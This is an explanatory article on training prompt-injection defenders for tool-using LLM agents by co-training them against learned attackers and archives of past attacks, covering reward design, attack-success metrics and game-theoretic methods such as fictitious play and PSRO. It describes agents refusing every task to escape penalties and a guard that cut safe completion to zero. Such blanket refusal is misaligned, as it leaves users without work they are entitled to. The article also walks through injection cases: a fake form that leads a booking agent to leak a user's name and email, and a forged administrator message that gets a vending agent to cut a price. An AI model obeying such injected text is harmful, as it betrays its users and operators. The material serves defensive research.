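# Training prompt-injection defenders against past attackers and stored attacks

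## Prompt injection and the training of attackers against defenders

Prompt injection is an attack in which text gets a large language model to follow instructions that nobody with authority over it has given. It works because the model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any web page it opens as one stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence on the page for an instruction it should follow. The risk is greatest for agents, which are models that call tools to read email, fill in forms or run programs, because they can act on the injected instructions.

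In a direct injection, the user types the injected text. Suppose a language school instructs its chatbot to answer only in French. A student sends a message formatted like a notice from the school, saying that the rule no longer applies, and the chatbot switches to English. In an indirect injection, the text is in content that the model retrieves while it works. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a simulated example with an invented user. An agent has to book the cheapest flight from New York to San Francisco, and an attacker has added a fake technical-support form to the page that asks for details identifying the user. The agent mistakes the form for a step in the booking and fills in a name and an email address.

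Such attacks also work on live systems. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that ran a vending machine at OpenAI's office and talked with customers over Slack. A model they had trained to write injections wrote a message with forged details that made the sender look like an administrator, and the agent responded by cutting an item's price to 50 cents.

The usual answer is an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources of text by authority, with system messages first, then developer messages, user messages and tool outputs. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), from OpenAI, sets out a method for training models to follow it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) states the rule that a model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only where it does not conflict with a higher-ranking one. The student's message ranks below the school's,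 so the chatbot should stay with French. The flight page ranks lowest, so it should not determine what the agent does with the user's email address. But the agent still needs the fares on that page, so it cannot protect itself by ignoring all tool content.

Models learn the hierarchy through training, and can break it by giving too much weight to lower-ranking text. A model trained on a collection of known injections may learn only what those injections look like. In *CoDeL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote by hand 48 attacks from AgentDojo, a public test suite for tool-using agents. They kept each attack's goal, position and target tool, but presented the malicious request as a plausible part of the work, so that the agent strayed from its task some steps later. Successful attacks rose from 3 to 10 against one defended model and from 4 to 26 against another defence. The sample is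 small, but the rewrites undid most of what the second defence had achieved without using a new kind of goal. This is a reason to train an attacker alongside the defender, so that the attacks change as the defences do.

### One round of co-training

Co-training relies on reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The method doesn't require anyone to write out the right answer, so it suits training an attacker when the best attacks aren't yet known.

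A round runs roughly as follows. The order is that of Wallace and colleagues, with the flight booking as the task.

1. The training program draws a task and picks an insertion point, the one place where the attacker may write. This could be a region of a web page or the body of an email. The program also sets the attacker's goal, for instance to obtain the user's email address.
2. The attacker sees the goal and part of the context, such as the user's last message and the original text of the page, and writes an injection. In this set-up it may first try drafts on the defender. The program discards those trials, and only the final text counts.
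3. Automatic checks reject an injection that breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider could not touch. A rejected injection earns nothing. Without this step the attacker would learn to win by means that no real attacker has.
4. The program puts the text in its place and lets the defender carry on with the booking.
5. Two separate checks follow: whether the attacker reached its goal, and whether the defender booked the right flight.
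6. Each side receives its reward, and the algorithm updates the weights of both models.

Other designs differ in when the attacker can write. Wang and colleagues let it write at every step of the task. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives it several insertion points, each usable once, and lets it read the defender's responses to its earlier attempts before writing again. The checks in step 5 can be simple. Wang and colleagues search the agent's tool calls for any piece of the invented personal data, while *CoER* runs fixed tests on the log of tool calls or on the final state of the simulated accounts.

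Neither the attacker nor the defender learns anything if one side always wins. Wang and colleagues compare several attempts at the same task and discard the group when all of them earn the same reward, because it does not show which behaviour to encourage. For the same reason, they train both models to copy successful episodes from larger models before starting reinforcement learning.

### Why the defender needs a reward for finishing

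A defender that earns its reward only by resisting has an easy way out. It can refuse every task, or stop before it opens the page. Wang and colleagues close off this escape by giving the defender +1 for finishing the task and −1 for failing, whether or not any data leaked. Write *S* for the share of episodes in which the defender finishes the task and the attack fails. The defender's average reward is then

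*S* − (1 − *S*) = 2*S* − 1.

The formula does not include the number of leaks. This defender receives the same penalty for leaking a password as for failing to book a flight, which is odd for a security measure. Both the attacker and the defender get −1 when the task fails without a leak, so the game is not strictly zero-sum (one side's gain always equal to the other's loss), although the paper describes it that way.

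Zhang and colleagues price the two failures differently. Their defender earns +1 for a safe completion, −0.2 when the attack fails but the task remains unfinished, and −1 whenever the attack succeeds, even if the flight gets booked. With *A* for the share of episodes in which the attack succeeds, the average reward is

*S* − *A* − 0.2(1 − *S* − *A*) = 1.2*S* − 0.8*A* − 0.2.

A defender that refuses everything scores −0.2. One that completes half its tasks safely and lets the attack succeed in the other half scores 0, so it ranks higher. This scoring may be reasonable when a breach means a wrong calendar entry, but it looks far too lenient for an agent with access to a bank account. A developer would want a heavier penalty than −1 for a breach there.

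Yang and colleagues removed the reward for progress to test its effect. On AgentDojo, safe completion fell from 83.1% to 49.2%, and the share of tasks finished with no attack present fell from 77.9% to 57.4%. They attributed the loss to a drift towards refusal. That can only be part of the explanation, because the attack success rate also rose from 4.2% to 11.9%, and it should have fallen if the model had only refused more.

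### Attack success rate and safe task completion

The two checks at the end of an episode give four possible outcomes, and most confusion about defences comes from reporting only some of them. Zhang and colleagues publish enough data to work out all four for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, before defence training. The table gives percentages of attacked episodes, averaged over three runs of 1,187 cases. The cells other than safe completion are calculated by subtraction.

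| | Task finished | Task not finished |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fails | 39.6 | 19.1 |
| Attack succeeds | 21.5 | 19.8 |

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked episodes in which the attacker reaches its goal (41.3%, the bottom row). Safe task completion is the share in which the model completes the user's task and the attack fails (39.6%, the top left cell). Zhang and colleagues call it Safe-U, Yang and colleagues call it utility under attack, and Wang and colleagues call it the task success rate. A plain count of finished tasks would be 61.1%, which includes the 21.5% of episodes in which the model completed the user's task but the attack also succeeded.

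If a defender refuses every request, all of its episodes land in the top right cell. Its ASR is zero, the best possible figure, but it is useless. Yang and colleagues published a similar result after fitting TSGuard, a separate model that checks an agent's steps, to an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B. The ASR on AgentDojo dropped from 18.9% to 3.4%, but safe completion dropped from 67.9% to zero. Even with no attack present, the agent finished only 18.4% of its tasks with the guard, against 72.7% without it. The problem seems to lie more in the pairing than in the guard itself, because the same guard slightly raised safe completion with a different base model.

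An incompetent defender can also have a low ASR. Zhang and colleagues tested a defender that its makers had trained against jailbreaks in chat, and their adaptive attacker succeeded against it in 2.36% of cases. Over all cases, attacked or not, the defender completed 5.22% of tasks safely. It completed only 7.64% of the tasks that contained no attack, so it was probably failing at the tasks themselves before it reached any injection. The untrained Qwen model in the table is much more useful, though its ASR is more than seventeen times as high. The comparison is unfair to the original method, which was never meant for tool use, but it shows that ASR alone is a poor measure of a defender.

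Two other details of the evaluation can change an ASR even if the defender stays the same. An agent that gives up early may never open the page containing the injection, and such episodes count as successful resistance unless the evaluators exclude them. The ASR also depends on the number of attempts. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues count a case as broken if at least one of many attempts works, which gives a higher ASR than scoring a single attempt.

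### Forgetting and cycling

Attackers and defenders that learn from each other do not always improve. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020), which evolves small programs to attack and defend computer networks, lists the known failures. Opponents may be too weak or too strong to learn from. A player may specialise against some opponents and neglect the rest. The pair may cycle through the same strategies, or a player may lose the ability to beat an opponent it once beat. Many of the remedies the paper reviews use an archive or another form of memory, mainly to address cycling and lost ability. These two failures are easily confused, but fixing one does not necessarily fix the other.

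Forgetting happens within one model, when an old attack that an earlier version of the defender had learned to resist starts to succeed more often. Every update changes the same weights, and if an old attack no longer appears in training, the reward does not reflect the weakening of the defence against it. This can happen without a live opponent. *COPA* (Sood, Gungor and Rosing, 2026) trained a model on nine types of injection, one after another in a fixed order. With one of the training methods it compared, the model's rate of resisting earlier types ended up on average 23 percentage points lower than it had been just after it learned each of them, even though the training kept bringing back stored examples. No attacker was being trained, so the drop could not have come from an attacker and defender cycling through strategies.

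In cycling, the attacker and defender repeatedly return to the same few tactics and defences, which can happen even if neither model forgets anything. Suppose an attacker has two tactics. It can plant a false notice on the first page an agent opens, which the agent could expose by checking a second source, or it can leave the first page alone and plant an injection in the second source. The defender learns to check the second source to counter the false notice. The attacker then switches to planting injections there, so the defender learns to stop checking, and the false notice works again. The defender may still be able to check, but it stopped because checking had begun to expose it to injections. A defender that could read the second source without obeying the injection would end the cycle, but one that cannot yet do this has no single habit that is safe against both tactics.

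Strategies in contests of this kind can't be ranked from best to worst, because A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) describes how such contests can cycle indefinitely. In the mathematical model of *Memory and limit cycles in rock-scissors-paper* (2015), players choose moves based on what they remember of their opponents' play. The game can settle down when memories are short, but cycles appear once enough players have long memories, because old moves are a poor guide to what opponents are doing now. Those players are far simpler than language models, but the result is a reason not to assume that a longer record of past opponents must make training steadier.

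The two failures can also reinforce each other. Wang and colleagues describe a defender that learns to counter an attacker's current pattern and so loses its defence against a previous one. The attacker then returns to the previous pattern, and the defender has to relearn the lost defence. They give this as a reason for their design, not as a measured result. In their example, a defender that kept both defences would end the cycle, because the attacker would gain nothing by going back. But in the example of the two sources, practice on old attacks would at best find a compromise between checking and not checking, until the model learned to do something better than either.

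An attack success rate (ASR) that rises and falls during training also does not prove that the attacker and defender are cycling. Wallace and colleagues saw ASR dip when the defender learned to stop a tactic, after which the attacker found a new one, as is supposed to happen in training.

### What an archive can hold

An archive is the stored set of past players or past attacks from which training draws, and it can hold three kinds of thing.

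Attacker checkpoints are saved copies of the attacker's weights from earlier in training. An old attacker can be reloaded as a frozen opponent and write new injections for tasks it has never seen, in the style it had learned by then. Wang and colleagues keep these checkpoints, following game-playing research that includes fictitious self-play, in which a player learns to respond to the average of its opponent's past strategies.

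Defender checkpoints help train the attacker. An attacker that trains against only the newest defender may overfit to that defender's quirks. Zhang and colleagues store checkpoints of both the attacker and the defender so that each also trains against older versions of the other.

Attack texts are the injections themselves, stored so that they can be replayed to the defender during training. They take up almost no space, and replaying them doesn't require running a second model, but they cannot adapt to a new page or to changes in the defender's behavior. Sood and colleagues store 60 examples, each pairing an attack with one safe and one unsafe response.

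## Why alternating training can cycle, and what past opponents change

An invented example shows how an attacker and a defender can cycle without forgetting anything. Suppose the attacker has three tactics, A, B and C, and there are three defenders, dA, dB and dC, each trained only against the tactic it is named after. The grid below, which game theorists call a payoff table, gives the ASR of each tactic against each defender.

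| | dA | dB | dC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Each defender almost stops the tactic it trained on, copes moderately with another and does badly against the one that remains.

### Training against the latest opponent

Suppose training starts with dA, and each side always trains against the newest version of the other. The attacker moves to its best response, which is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent. Its best response to dA is B, with an ASR of 0.8. The defender's best response to B is dB, which lowers the ASR to 0.1. The attacker then switches to C, which raises the ASR to 0.8 again, and the defender switches to dC, which lowers it to 0.1. The attacker's best response to dC is A, and the defender's best response to A is dA, where training started. The sequence dA, B, dB, C, dC, A repeats for as long as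 training continues.

A fresh attacker will reach an ASR of 0.8 against whichever defender the developer releases, even though the training curves would look healthy. Every defender update cuts the ASR from 0.8 to 0.1, and every attacker update exposes a new weakness. The cycle involves no forgetting, since the second dA is exactly as good as the first.

Now suppose the developer keeps all three defenders and picks one uniformly at random for each task. Tactic A succeeds with probability (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.8)/3 = 0.433. B and C have the same three success rates in a different order, so they also average 0.433, and the attacker gains nothing by switching tactics. If the attacker also picks its tactics uniformly at random, the ASR is 0.433 against each defender, so the developer gains nothing by switching either. These two mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can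 gain by changing strategy alone.

The same idea works for a table of any size. Write *a*ᵢⱼ for the success of tactic *i* against defender *j*, *x*ᵢ for the attacker's probability of using tactic *i*, and *y*ⱼ for the developer's probability of picking defender *j*. Then

minⱼ Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*a*ᵢⱼ ≤ *v* ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ *y*ⱼ*a*ᵢⱼ.

The left side is the ASR that the attacker's mixture *x* guarantees, even against the defender's best response. The right side is the highest ASR that any tactic can reach against the defender's mixture *y*. In a zero-sum game, some pair of mixtures makes the two sides equal, and the number they share, *v*, is the value of the game, which here is 0.433.

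### Fictitious play

Nobody has the full table when training begins, so the players have to find the equilibrium during training. George W. Brown suggested a method in a 1949 RAND report and published it in 1951 as fictitious play. Each player chooses its best response to the average of everything its opponent has played so far. This differs from the cycling procedure only in that each player responds to its opponent's whole history instead of the latest opponent.

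In the example it works as follows, if the two sides move in turn and ties go to A and dA.

| Defenders in the record | Newest defender | Best tactic against the average | Its ASR against the average | Highest ASR against the newest defender alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dA | B | 0.800 | 0.8 |
| 2 | dB | C | 0.600 | 0.8 |
| 3 | dC | all equal | 0.433 | 0.8 |
| 4 | dA | B | 0.525 | 0.8 |
| 5 | dB | C | 0.500 | 0.8 |
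| 6 | dC | all equal | 0.433 | 0.8 |
| 7 | dA | B | 0.486 | 0.8 |
| 100 | dA | B | 0.437 | 0.8 |

The average defender gets steadily harder to beat, apart from a small setback each time a new round of three begins. Fictitious play still goes through dA, dB and dC in order, though, and the newest defender doesn't improve: after a hundred rounds it is as easy to attack as the first. The average strategy converges, but the theory guarantees nothing about the last model trained.

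Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that this happens in every finite two-player zero-sum game. After any number of rounds, the record gives a lower and an upper bound on the value, and Robinson showed that these bounds always converge to it. In the example, the bounds are 0.35 and 0.525 after four rounds, and 0.430 and 0.437 after a hundred. Her proof works up from smaller tables to larger ones. If some tactic or defender is never a best response during a long stretch of rounds, play follows a smaller table, for which the result already holds. Otherwise every choice is a best response at some point, which keeps the running totals for the different choices close together.

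Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that modern textbooks have players update their beliefs in a different order than Brown did. The order doesn't matter for zero-sum games, because Robinson's proof covers both simultaneous and alternating updates, though she noted that alternating updates seemed to converge faster in numerical examples.

A more practical worry is that convergence may be slow. The example gets close to its value in a handful of rounds because it has only three tactics and a symmetrical table. For games in general, the error may shrink only in proportion to 1/√*n* after *n* rounds, according to a long-standing conjecture, so halving it would take four times as many rounds. Each round of co-training requires training a language model, so a developer may manage only ten or twenty rounds.

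### Fictitious self-play

Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, adapted the method to games with many steps and hidden information, such as poker. A table for such a game would need a row for every complete plan of what to do in every situation, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of situations. An agent booking a flight faces a similar problem because it makes a new choice after every page it reads.

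Their method avoids the table by training two models for each player. The first uses reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response to the opponent's average strategy by playing against it. The second uses supervised learning (training on examples to copy) to imitate the player's own average behaviour so far. The second model is the one that approaches the equilibrium.

The convergence result tolerates imperfect best responses only if their shortfall shrinks to zero over time. That is less demanding than it sounds, because each new round changes the average less than the round before, so a player can build on what it has already learned. Suppose a response falls short of the best by at most ε, and the opponent's next strategy enters the average with weight α. Then the same response falls short of the best against the new average by at most

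ε + α(*R* − ε),

where *R* is the range of possible payoffs. With *R* = 1 and ε = 0.05, a new opponent with weight 0.1 can raise the shortfall to 0.145, but one with weight 0.01 can raise it only to about 0.06. Later rounds may therefore need only a modest amount of extra training.

In language-model training, developers usually approximate the average more crudely, by keeping old checkpoints and picking one at random for each episode, as Wang and colleagues do with their attackers. This takes storage but avoids training an imitator. With either method, the accuracy of the average depends on what was stored. Heinrich and colleagues kept past play in a fixed-size memory, dropping the oldest episodes when it was full, and they warn that such a finite memory can bias the average.

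### The hall of fame

In 1997 Rosin and Belew proposed a similar remedy for evolving competing populations of programs. Their "hall of fame" keeps the best program from every generation and tests new programs against a sample of these past winners as well as current opponents. They intended it as a practical way to keep steadier pressure on programs to improve, and did not guarantee that it would reach an equilibrium.

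A version that uses fewer resources keeps only the champions of the last few generations, but training can still cycle. In the example, this happens if each side trains against only the other's last two strategies. The attacker does best against dA and dB with C, which scores 0.6. The defender has just faced B and C, so it moves to dC. The best tactic against dB and dC is A, which also scores 0.6, and the defender returns to dA. The cycle continues indefinitely, with the attacker scoring 0.6 instead of 0.8. A record has to reach back at least three rounds to hold all three defenders, and in a real run nobody knows the length of the cycle beforehand. Neighbouring checkpoints also tend to be similar, so a short record may have very little variety even if it contains many files.

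Nolfi and Pagliuca (2024) compared several ways of building and using archives of opponents in a contest between predators and prey. All of them led to progress in the long run, but at different rates and with different amounts of backsliding. So it matters which opponents are stored and how they are sampled, even when every option beats having no archive.

### Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

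Fictitious play gives each past opponent equal weight, including those that no longer pose any threat. The double oracle method works out the weights instead. It has three steps:

1. Solve the game among the strategies saved so far, which gives a mixture for each side.
2. Let each side find its best response to the other's mixture, choosing from all possible strategies and not only the saved ones.
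3. Add the new strategies to the saved sets and repeat, stopping when neither side can find anything better than what it has.

With only A and dA saved, the attacker finds B. The defender finds nothing new, because dA is already the best response to A. In the next round the attacker plays only B, and the defender finds dB. Each side now has two strategies, so the method solves for the mixture each should use. If the defender uses dA with probability *q*, tactic A succeeds with probability 0.4 − 0.3*q* and tactic B with probability 0.1 + 0.7*q*. These are equal at *q* = 0.3, so the defender uses dA 30% of the time and dB 70%. By the same reasoning, the attacker uses A 70% of the time and B 30%, and the value is 0.31. But C succeeds against this defender mixture with probability 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.68, so the method continues.

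| Saved tactics | Saved defenders | Value among the saved strategies | Best newcomer | ASR with the newcomer | Newcomer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dA | 0.10 | B | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| A, B | dA | 0.80 | dB | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| A, B | dA, dB | 0.31 | C | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| A, B, C | dA, dB | 0.545 | dC | 0.209 | 0.336 |
| A, B, C | dA, dB, dC | 0.433 | none | | 0 |

The last column shows how much a side gains by adding a new best response. A fixed strategy's exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent can gain against it. The value in the third column is a poor guide to safety until the end. When that value is 0.31, the defender looks better off than in the final equilibrium, but only because the attacker hasn't discovered C yet.

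Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey, *Policy Space Response Oracles*, that double oracle must reach an equilibrium in any finite game, but may have to add every strategy first. It has to do so in the example, and also in rock-paper-scissors, where the only equilibrium uses all three moves. In some many-step games, the number of rounds can grow exponentially. The space of possible injections is so large that a guarantee that may require trying every strategy is of little practical use.

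*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) extended double oracle to trained models and called the result policy-space response oracles (PSRO). A policy is a complete way of behaving, such as one saved checkpoint. Reinforcement learning trains each new policy against opponents drawn from the current mixture. The program then runs episodes to fill in the new cells of the payoff table and uses the completed table to compute the next mixture.

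In this framework, the main ways of choosing a training opponent differ only in how they weight the list. Putting all the weight on the last saved opponent gives the alternating training that cycled in the example. If all the weight goes on the opponent still being trained, both sides learn at once. Equal weights on all saved opponents give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle.

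Equilibrium weights can drop a tactic that defenders still need to resist, as the fourth row of the table shows. When dA and dB are the only defenders, C does better than A against both, so the attacker's mixture gives A no weight. The next defender, dC, therefore trains only on B and C, and it lets A through 80% of the time. Lanctot and colleagues guard against this by giving every saved policy a minimum share of the training. A 10% minimum for each tactic here would keep A in the training. The best of the three available defenders would still be dC, but a real model's behaviour can change by degrees, so the training would reward keeping some defence against A.

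Computing the weights also takes many episodes. With ten saved attackers and ten saved defenders, the table has 100 cells, and adding one of each creates 21 more. At 500 episodes per cell, that is 10,500 episodes before the next round can start. Lanctot and colleagues therefore also built a version that trains a fixed number of policies in parallel and estimates the weights from play during training. It needs no stored table, but it works from slightly outdated copies of the other policies.

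Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* that a policy trained against a fixed mixture of opponents may be weak once the opponent changes that mixture, and that standard PSRO doesn't guarantee that exploitability falls from one round to the next. Their version adjusts the weights on the saved opponents while the new policy is still learning, so that the policy keeps training against those that beat it. They prove that this keeps exploitability from rising between rounds, and they report that in two small poker games it ran fifty times faster at similar exploitability. Those games are much smaller than the task of an agent reading web pages, where finding a good response to any mixture is the hard part.

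### Does the cycle apply to language models?

The three-by-three table leaves out the fact that a model reads the injection before it acts, whereas players in rock-paper-scissors commit to a move before seeing their opponent's. One model could in principle respond to A as dA does, to B as dB does and to C as dC does, so it would not need to mix.

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) train a chat model to resist an attacker that rewrites harmful requests. They treat each exchange as a game in which the attacker moves first, and their theory uses a subgame perfect equilibrium, which has two conditions. The defender's response to every possible attacker text must maximise the defender's expected reward, and the attacker must choose the texts that do best against such a defender. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is a weaker requirement, because the defender has to respond optimally only to texts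 that the attacker actually sends. Its responses to other texts can be worse, as long as they are not so bad that the attacker would start sending those texts.

Wen and colleagues call a response safe if its reward is at least zero. They prove that if every text has a safe fallback, such as a refusal, a defender in this equilibrium always responds safely. This is because every response the defender uses must earn the highest reward available for that text, which can't be lower than the fallback's reward and is therefore at least zero.

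For an agent with a task to finish, the result depends on how the developer scores failure. Zhang and colleagues penalize the defender 0.2 for stopping without finishing and 1 for letting an attack succeed. Stopping is always possible, so a defender that responds optimally to every page, and knows what each action will lead to, never lets an attack through. Wang and colleagues give a score of −1 for both an unfinished task and a leak. A defender that sees no safe way to finish then has no reason to prefer stopping to leaking, so the theorem doesn't rule out leaks.

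The definition also assumes that the text contains everything the defender needs to know. Wen and colleagues write the reward as depending only on the text and the response, but the reward they use in training also depends on the original request that was rewritten to produce the text. A refusal earns points if that request was harmful and loses points if it was harmless. If a harmful and a harmless request can lead to the same wording, no response is right for both, and the defender has to guess how often each occurs. An agent faces the same problem with a notice on a web page that might be genuine. Reading the text before responding removes much of the guesswork found in rock-paper-scissors, but some remains when a forgery is hard to distinguish from the real thing.

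Now suppose there is also a defender, dAll, with an ASR of 0.15 against each of the three tactics. The value of the game drops from 0.433 to 0.15, because dAll alone holds every tactic to that rate and any mixture that includes the specialists does worse. The defender therefore no longer needs to mix at equilibrium.

Training against only the latest attacker would still miss it. Against A alone, dA has an ASR of 0.10 and dAll has 0.15, so dA is the best response, and the old cycle continues with a better defender available all along. The cycle ends only if training includes a mixture of tactics. If A makes up a share *s* of the attacks, the ASR against dA is at least

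0.1*s* + 0.4(1 − *s*) = 0.4 − 0.3*s*,

which is above 0.15 whenever *s* is below five sixths. The same holds for dB and B, and for dC and C. So if no tactic makes up five sixths or more of the attacks in training, dAll is the best response. Once the defender settles on it, the attacker gains nothing by changing tactics. An archive could supply that mixture, and in this example a fairly small share of old attacks would be enough.

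A real run can therefore cycle for several reasons. The tactics may beat one another in a circle, with no good defence against all of them. But the defender may instead have trained too narrowly, as in the example, or learned a broad defence and then forgotten it. A small model may also lack the capacity to tell the tactics apart while it works.

The broad defence may also sacrifice too much usefulness. Suppose that, against an equal mixture of the tactics, a specialist completes half its tasks safely, while dAll refuses so often that it completes only 20%. Under Zhang and colleagues' scoring, the specialist averages about 0.05 and dAll −0.08. Training would favour the specialist, even though attacks succeed against dAll about a third as often. More practice on old attacks would not help here unless the developer also changed the reward or found a defence that refuses less.

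Some evidence suggests that attacks on chat models have a cyclical structure. In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) use a method close to PSRO and report that their game fits the "spinning top" hypothesis, under which strategies of middling strength form many cycles and the strongest form few. But a payoff table of trained models depends on their training as well as the game, so it would lack dAll whether no such defender can exist or training failed to find one.

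### Where the convergence guarantees stop

The theorems behind fictitious play and PSRO make assumptions that language-model training doesn't meet. The most serious problem is the assumption about best responses. Robinson's proof requires each player to choose an exact best response in every round, and fictitious self-play requires the error in those responses to shrink to zero. Wen and colleagues call an exact equilibrium generally intractable for language models, so they update each side for a fixed number of steps while keeping the other unchanged. This improves the response but doesn't necessarily find the best one.

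In the double oracle table, suppose the attacker's training fails to find C after dA and dB are in place. The method then stops and reports a value of 0.31, while the true risk is 0.68. A weak attacker makes any defender look safer than it is. Bighashdel and colleagues explain that measuring with approximate best responses gives only a lower bound on the possible gain. When a search fails, an attacker with more resources might still find a better attack.

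The guarantees also assume a zero-sum game, though some departures from this don't matter. In *MAGIC* the attacker receives the negative of the defender's reward plus a bonus for writing in the required format. The bonus depends only on what the attacker writes, so it doesn't change which response is best for the defender, and fictitious play behaves as it would in a zero-sum game. The scoring of Wang and colleagues is a larger departure, because both sides lose when the task fails without a leak. The attacker therefore scores higher when the task is finished with a leak than when it fails without one, while the defender scores the same in both cases. Fictitious play still converges in some games that are not zero-sum, but it has no general guarantee there. Such games can also have several equilibria with different payoffs, and even one is much harder to compute.

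The guarantee is also for a mixture of models, while developers normally release one. To hold the attacker to the example's success rate of 0.433, a developer would have to keep dA, dB and dC in service and draw one at random for each task, without letting the attacker know which. Even then, an attacker who can try again does much better. If a defender is drawn independently for each attempt, the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.433)³, or about 0.82, which is slightly higher than for one attempt against a single known defender.

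Developers could avoid running several models side by side by releasing the imitating model from fictitious self-play, but that model would copy the specialists' weaknesses as well as their strengths. Most developers who use an archive instead hope that training a defender against many past attackers will produce one like dAll, which is good enough against every tactic to work alone. This hope is reasonable because the model reads each injection before it acts, but none of these theorems guarantees this result.

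## Sampling evenly from all past attackers

In ARLAS, a method Wang and colleagues published in October 2025, every saved attacker is equally likely to be the defender's next opponent. This is one of the simplest ways to use an archive, so ARLAS is a good example for examining the benefits and drawbacks of training against past attackers.

### The game and the warm-up

The tasks come from BrowserGym, a test suite in which an agent reads a simplified text version of a web page and uses tools to act on it, such as by clicking a button or filling in a field. Wang and colleagues added invented personal details, such as an address and a password, to the agent's prompt. Before each of the agent's actions, the attacker reads the task and the page and writes an injection, which the program inserts at a random line. An episode lasts at most five steps and ends immediately if the agent leaks the personal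 details. The attacker gets +1 for a leak and −1 otherwise. The agent gets +1 only for finishing its task.

In the warm-up, two larger models, Gemma3 27B and Qwen3 32B, played 10,000 episodes. Gemma3 12B and Qwen3 14B, the models to be trained, then learned to copy the successful side's moves from the episodes in which either side reached its goal. Some pages lacked the information needed to finish the task, so the later reinforcement learning used only tasks that Gemma3 27B had completed more than 20% of the time.

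### One iteration

Each iteration covers 128 tasks with 16 episodes per task, or 2,048 episodes. The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each episode with the others on the same task. If *r* is the defender's final reward in one episode, the advantage of that episode is

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

The update makes the defender's actions in that episode more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the defender finishes 4 of the 16 episodes safely. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. On an easier task with 12 successes, each success would have an advantage of only +0.58. The attacker learns in the same way from its own rewards. A penalty discourages both the attacker and the defender from moving away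 from the warm-up model, which may limit forgetting even without an archive.

In ARLAS, only the defender trains by a form of fictitious self-play, facing past as well as current attackers. In iteration *i* the archive holds *i* attackers, including the current one, and the program draws one at random for each of the defender's episodes. The attacker trains only against the latest defender because Wang and colleagues want it to look for new attacks on the most robust defender available. They argue that training against older defenders would reward it for repeating exploits that no longer work. Zhang and colleagues train the attacker against past defenders too.

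In the example with three tactics, this pairing quickly finds the broad defender dAll. The attacker answers dA with B, and the defender moves to dB. The attacker then switches to C, so the defender's next opponents are half B and half C. Against that mixture dC has an ASR of 0.25 and dAll 0.15, so the defender moves to dAll, and no tactic has an ASR above 0.15 against it. A one-sided archive can lead training to a good general defence only if one exists. If only the three specialists exist, the newest defender keeps cycling, as it did under fictitious play.

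### The newest attacker's shrinking share

Even sampling gives the newest attacker less and less of the defender's time. At iteration 15 it appears in about 1 episode in 15, or roughly 137 of 2,048. The imbalance is larger over the whole run, because the first attacker is available in every iteration and the last in only one. Over *N* iterations, attacker *j* can expect to appear in

2,048 × (1/*j* + 1/(*j* + 1) + … + 1/*N*)

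episodes. With *N* = 15, that is about 6,800 for the first attacker and 137 for the fifteenth. The first five attackers take up 68% of the defender's training and the last five only 7%. Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, describe the same bias in game-playing agents, and worry that it ties the learner to early opponents that often play at random.

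Suppose the fifteenth attacker has found a tactic that works half the time, while the fourteen older ones each succeed in 5% of episodes. Sampling evenly from all fifteen gives an ASR of only 8% during the defender's training, and more than half of the leaks the defender learns from (about 96 of 164) come from the older attackers. The new tactic stays in the archive, so the defender will face it again if training continues. But when training ends, the defender will have had the least practice against the last attackers, which are usually the strongest.

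The defender still learns to book the flight in episodes with attackers it already beats, but it learns little about security.

Training the attacker requires further computation. The published pseudocode uses a single batch of episodes to update both models, but the text describes different pairings for the two. If both models shared one batch, the newest attacker would have only about 137 episodes of its own to learn from at iteration 15. A developer copying the method would do better to run a separate batch for the attacker.

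### Mixed opponents within a group

Drawing an attacker for each episode may also make the defender's training noisier, though this is an inference from the published description and Wang and colleagues did not measure it. GRPO usually compares several answers to the same question, as in *Seirênes* (2026), which trains a model on reasoning problems, so differences in reward reflect differences in the answers. In ARLAS, the 16 episodes on a task can involve attackers of very different strength, so a defender may earn a high advantage either because it responded well or because it drew a weak opponent.

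Suppose a group of 16 episodes is split evenly between a weak attacker and a strong one, and the defender finishes 6 of 8 safely against the weak attacker and 2 of 8 against the strong one. The group's mean reward is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, so the average advantage is +0.5 against the weak attacker and −0.5 against the strong one. The choice of attacker alone accounts for a quarter of the variance in reward. Over many groups these offsets should largely cancel, because encouraging everything the defender does against a given attacker favours no action over another. They don't cancel within a single group of 16, so the main effect is probably noise rather than bias.

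The problem is worse when the defender always beats the weak attacker and always loses to the strong one. If each attacker had its own group, all the rewards within a group would be the same, and the program would discard both groups as uninformative. The mixed group contains both wins and losses, so the program keeps it, and the defender trains on advantages of +1 and −1 that depend only on which attacker the program drew.

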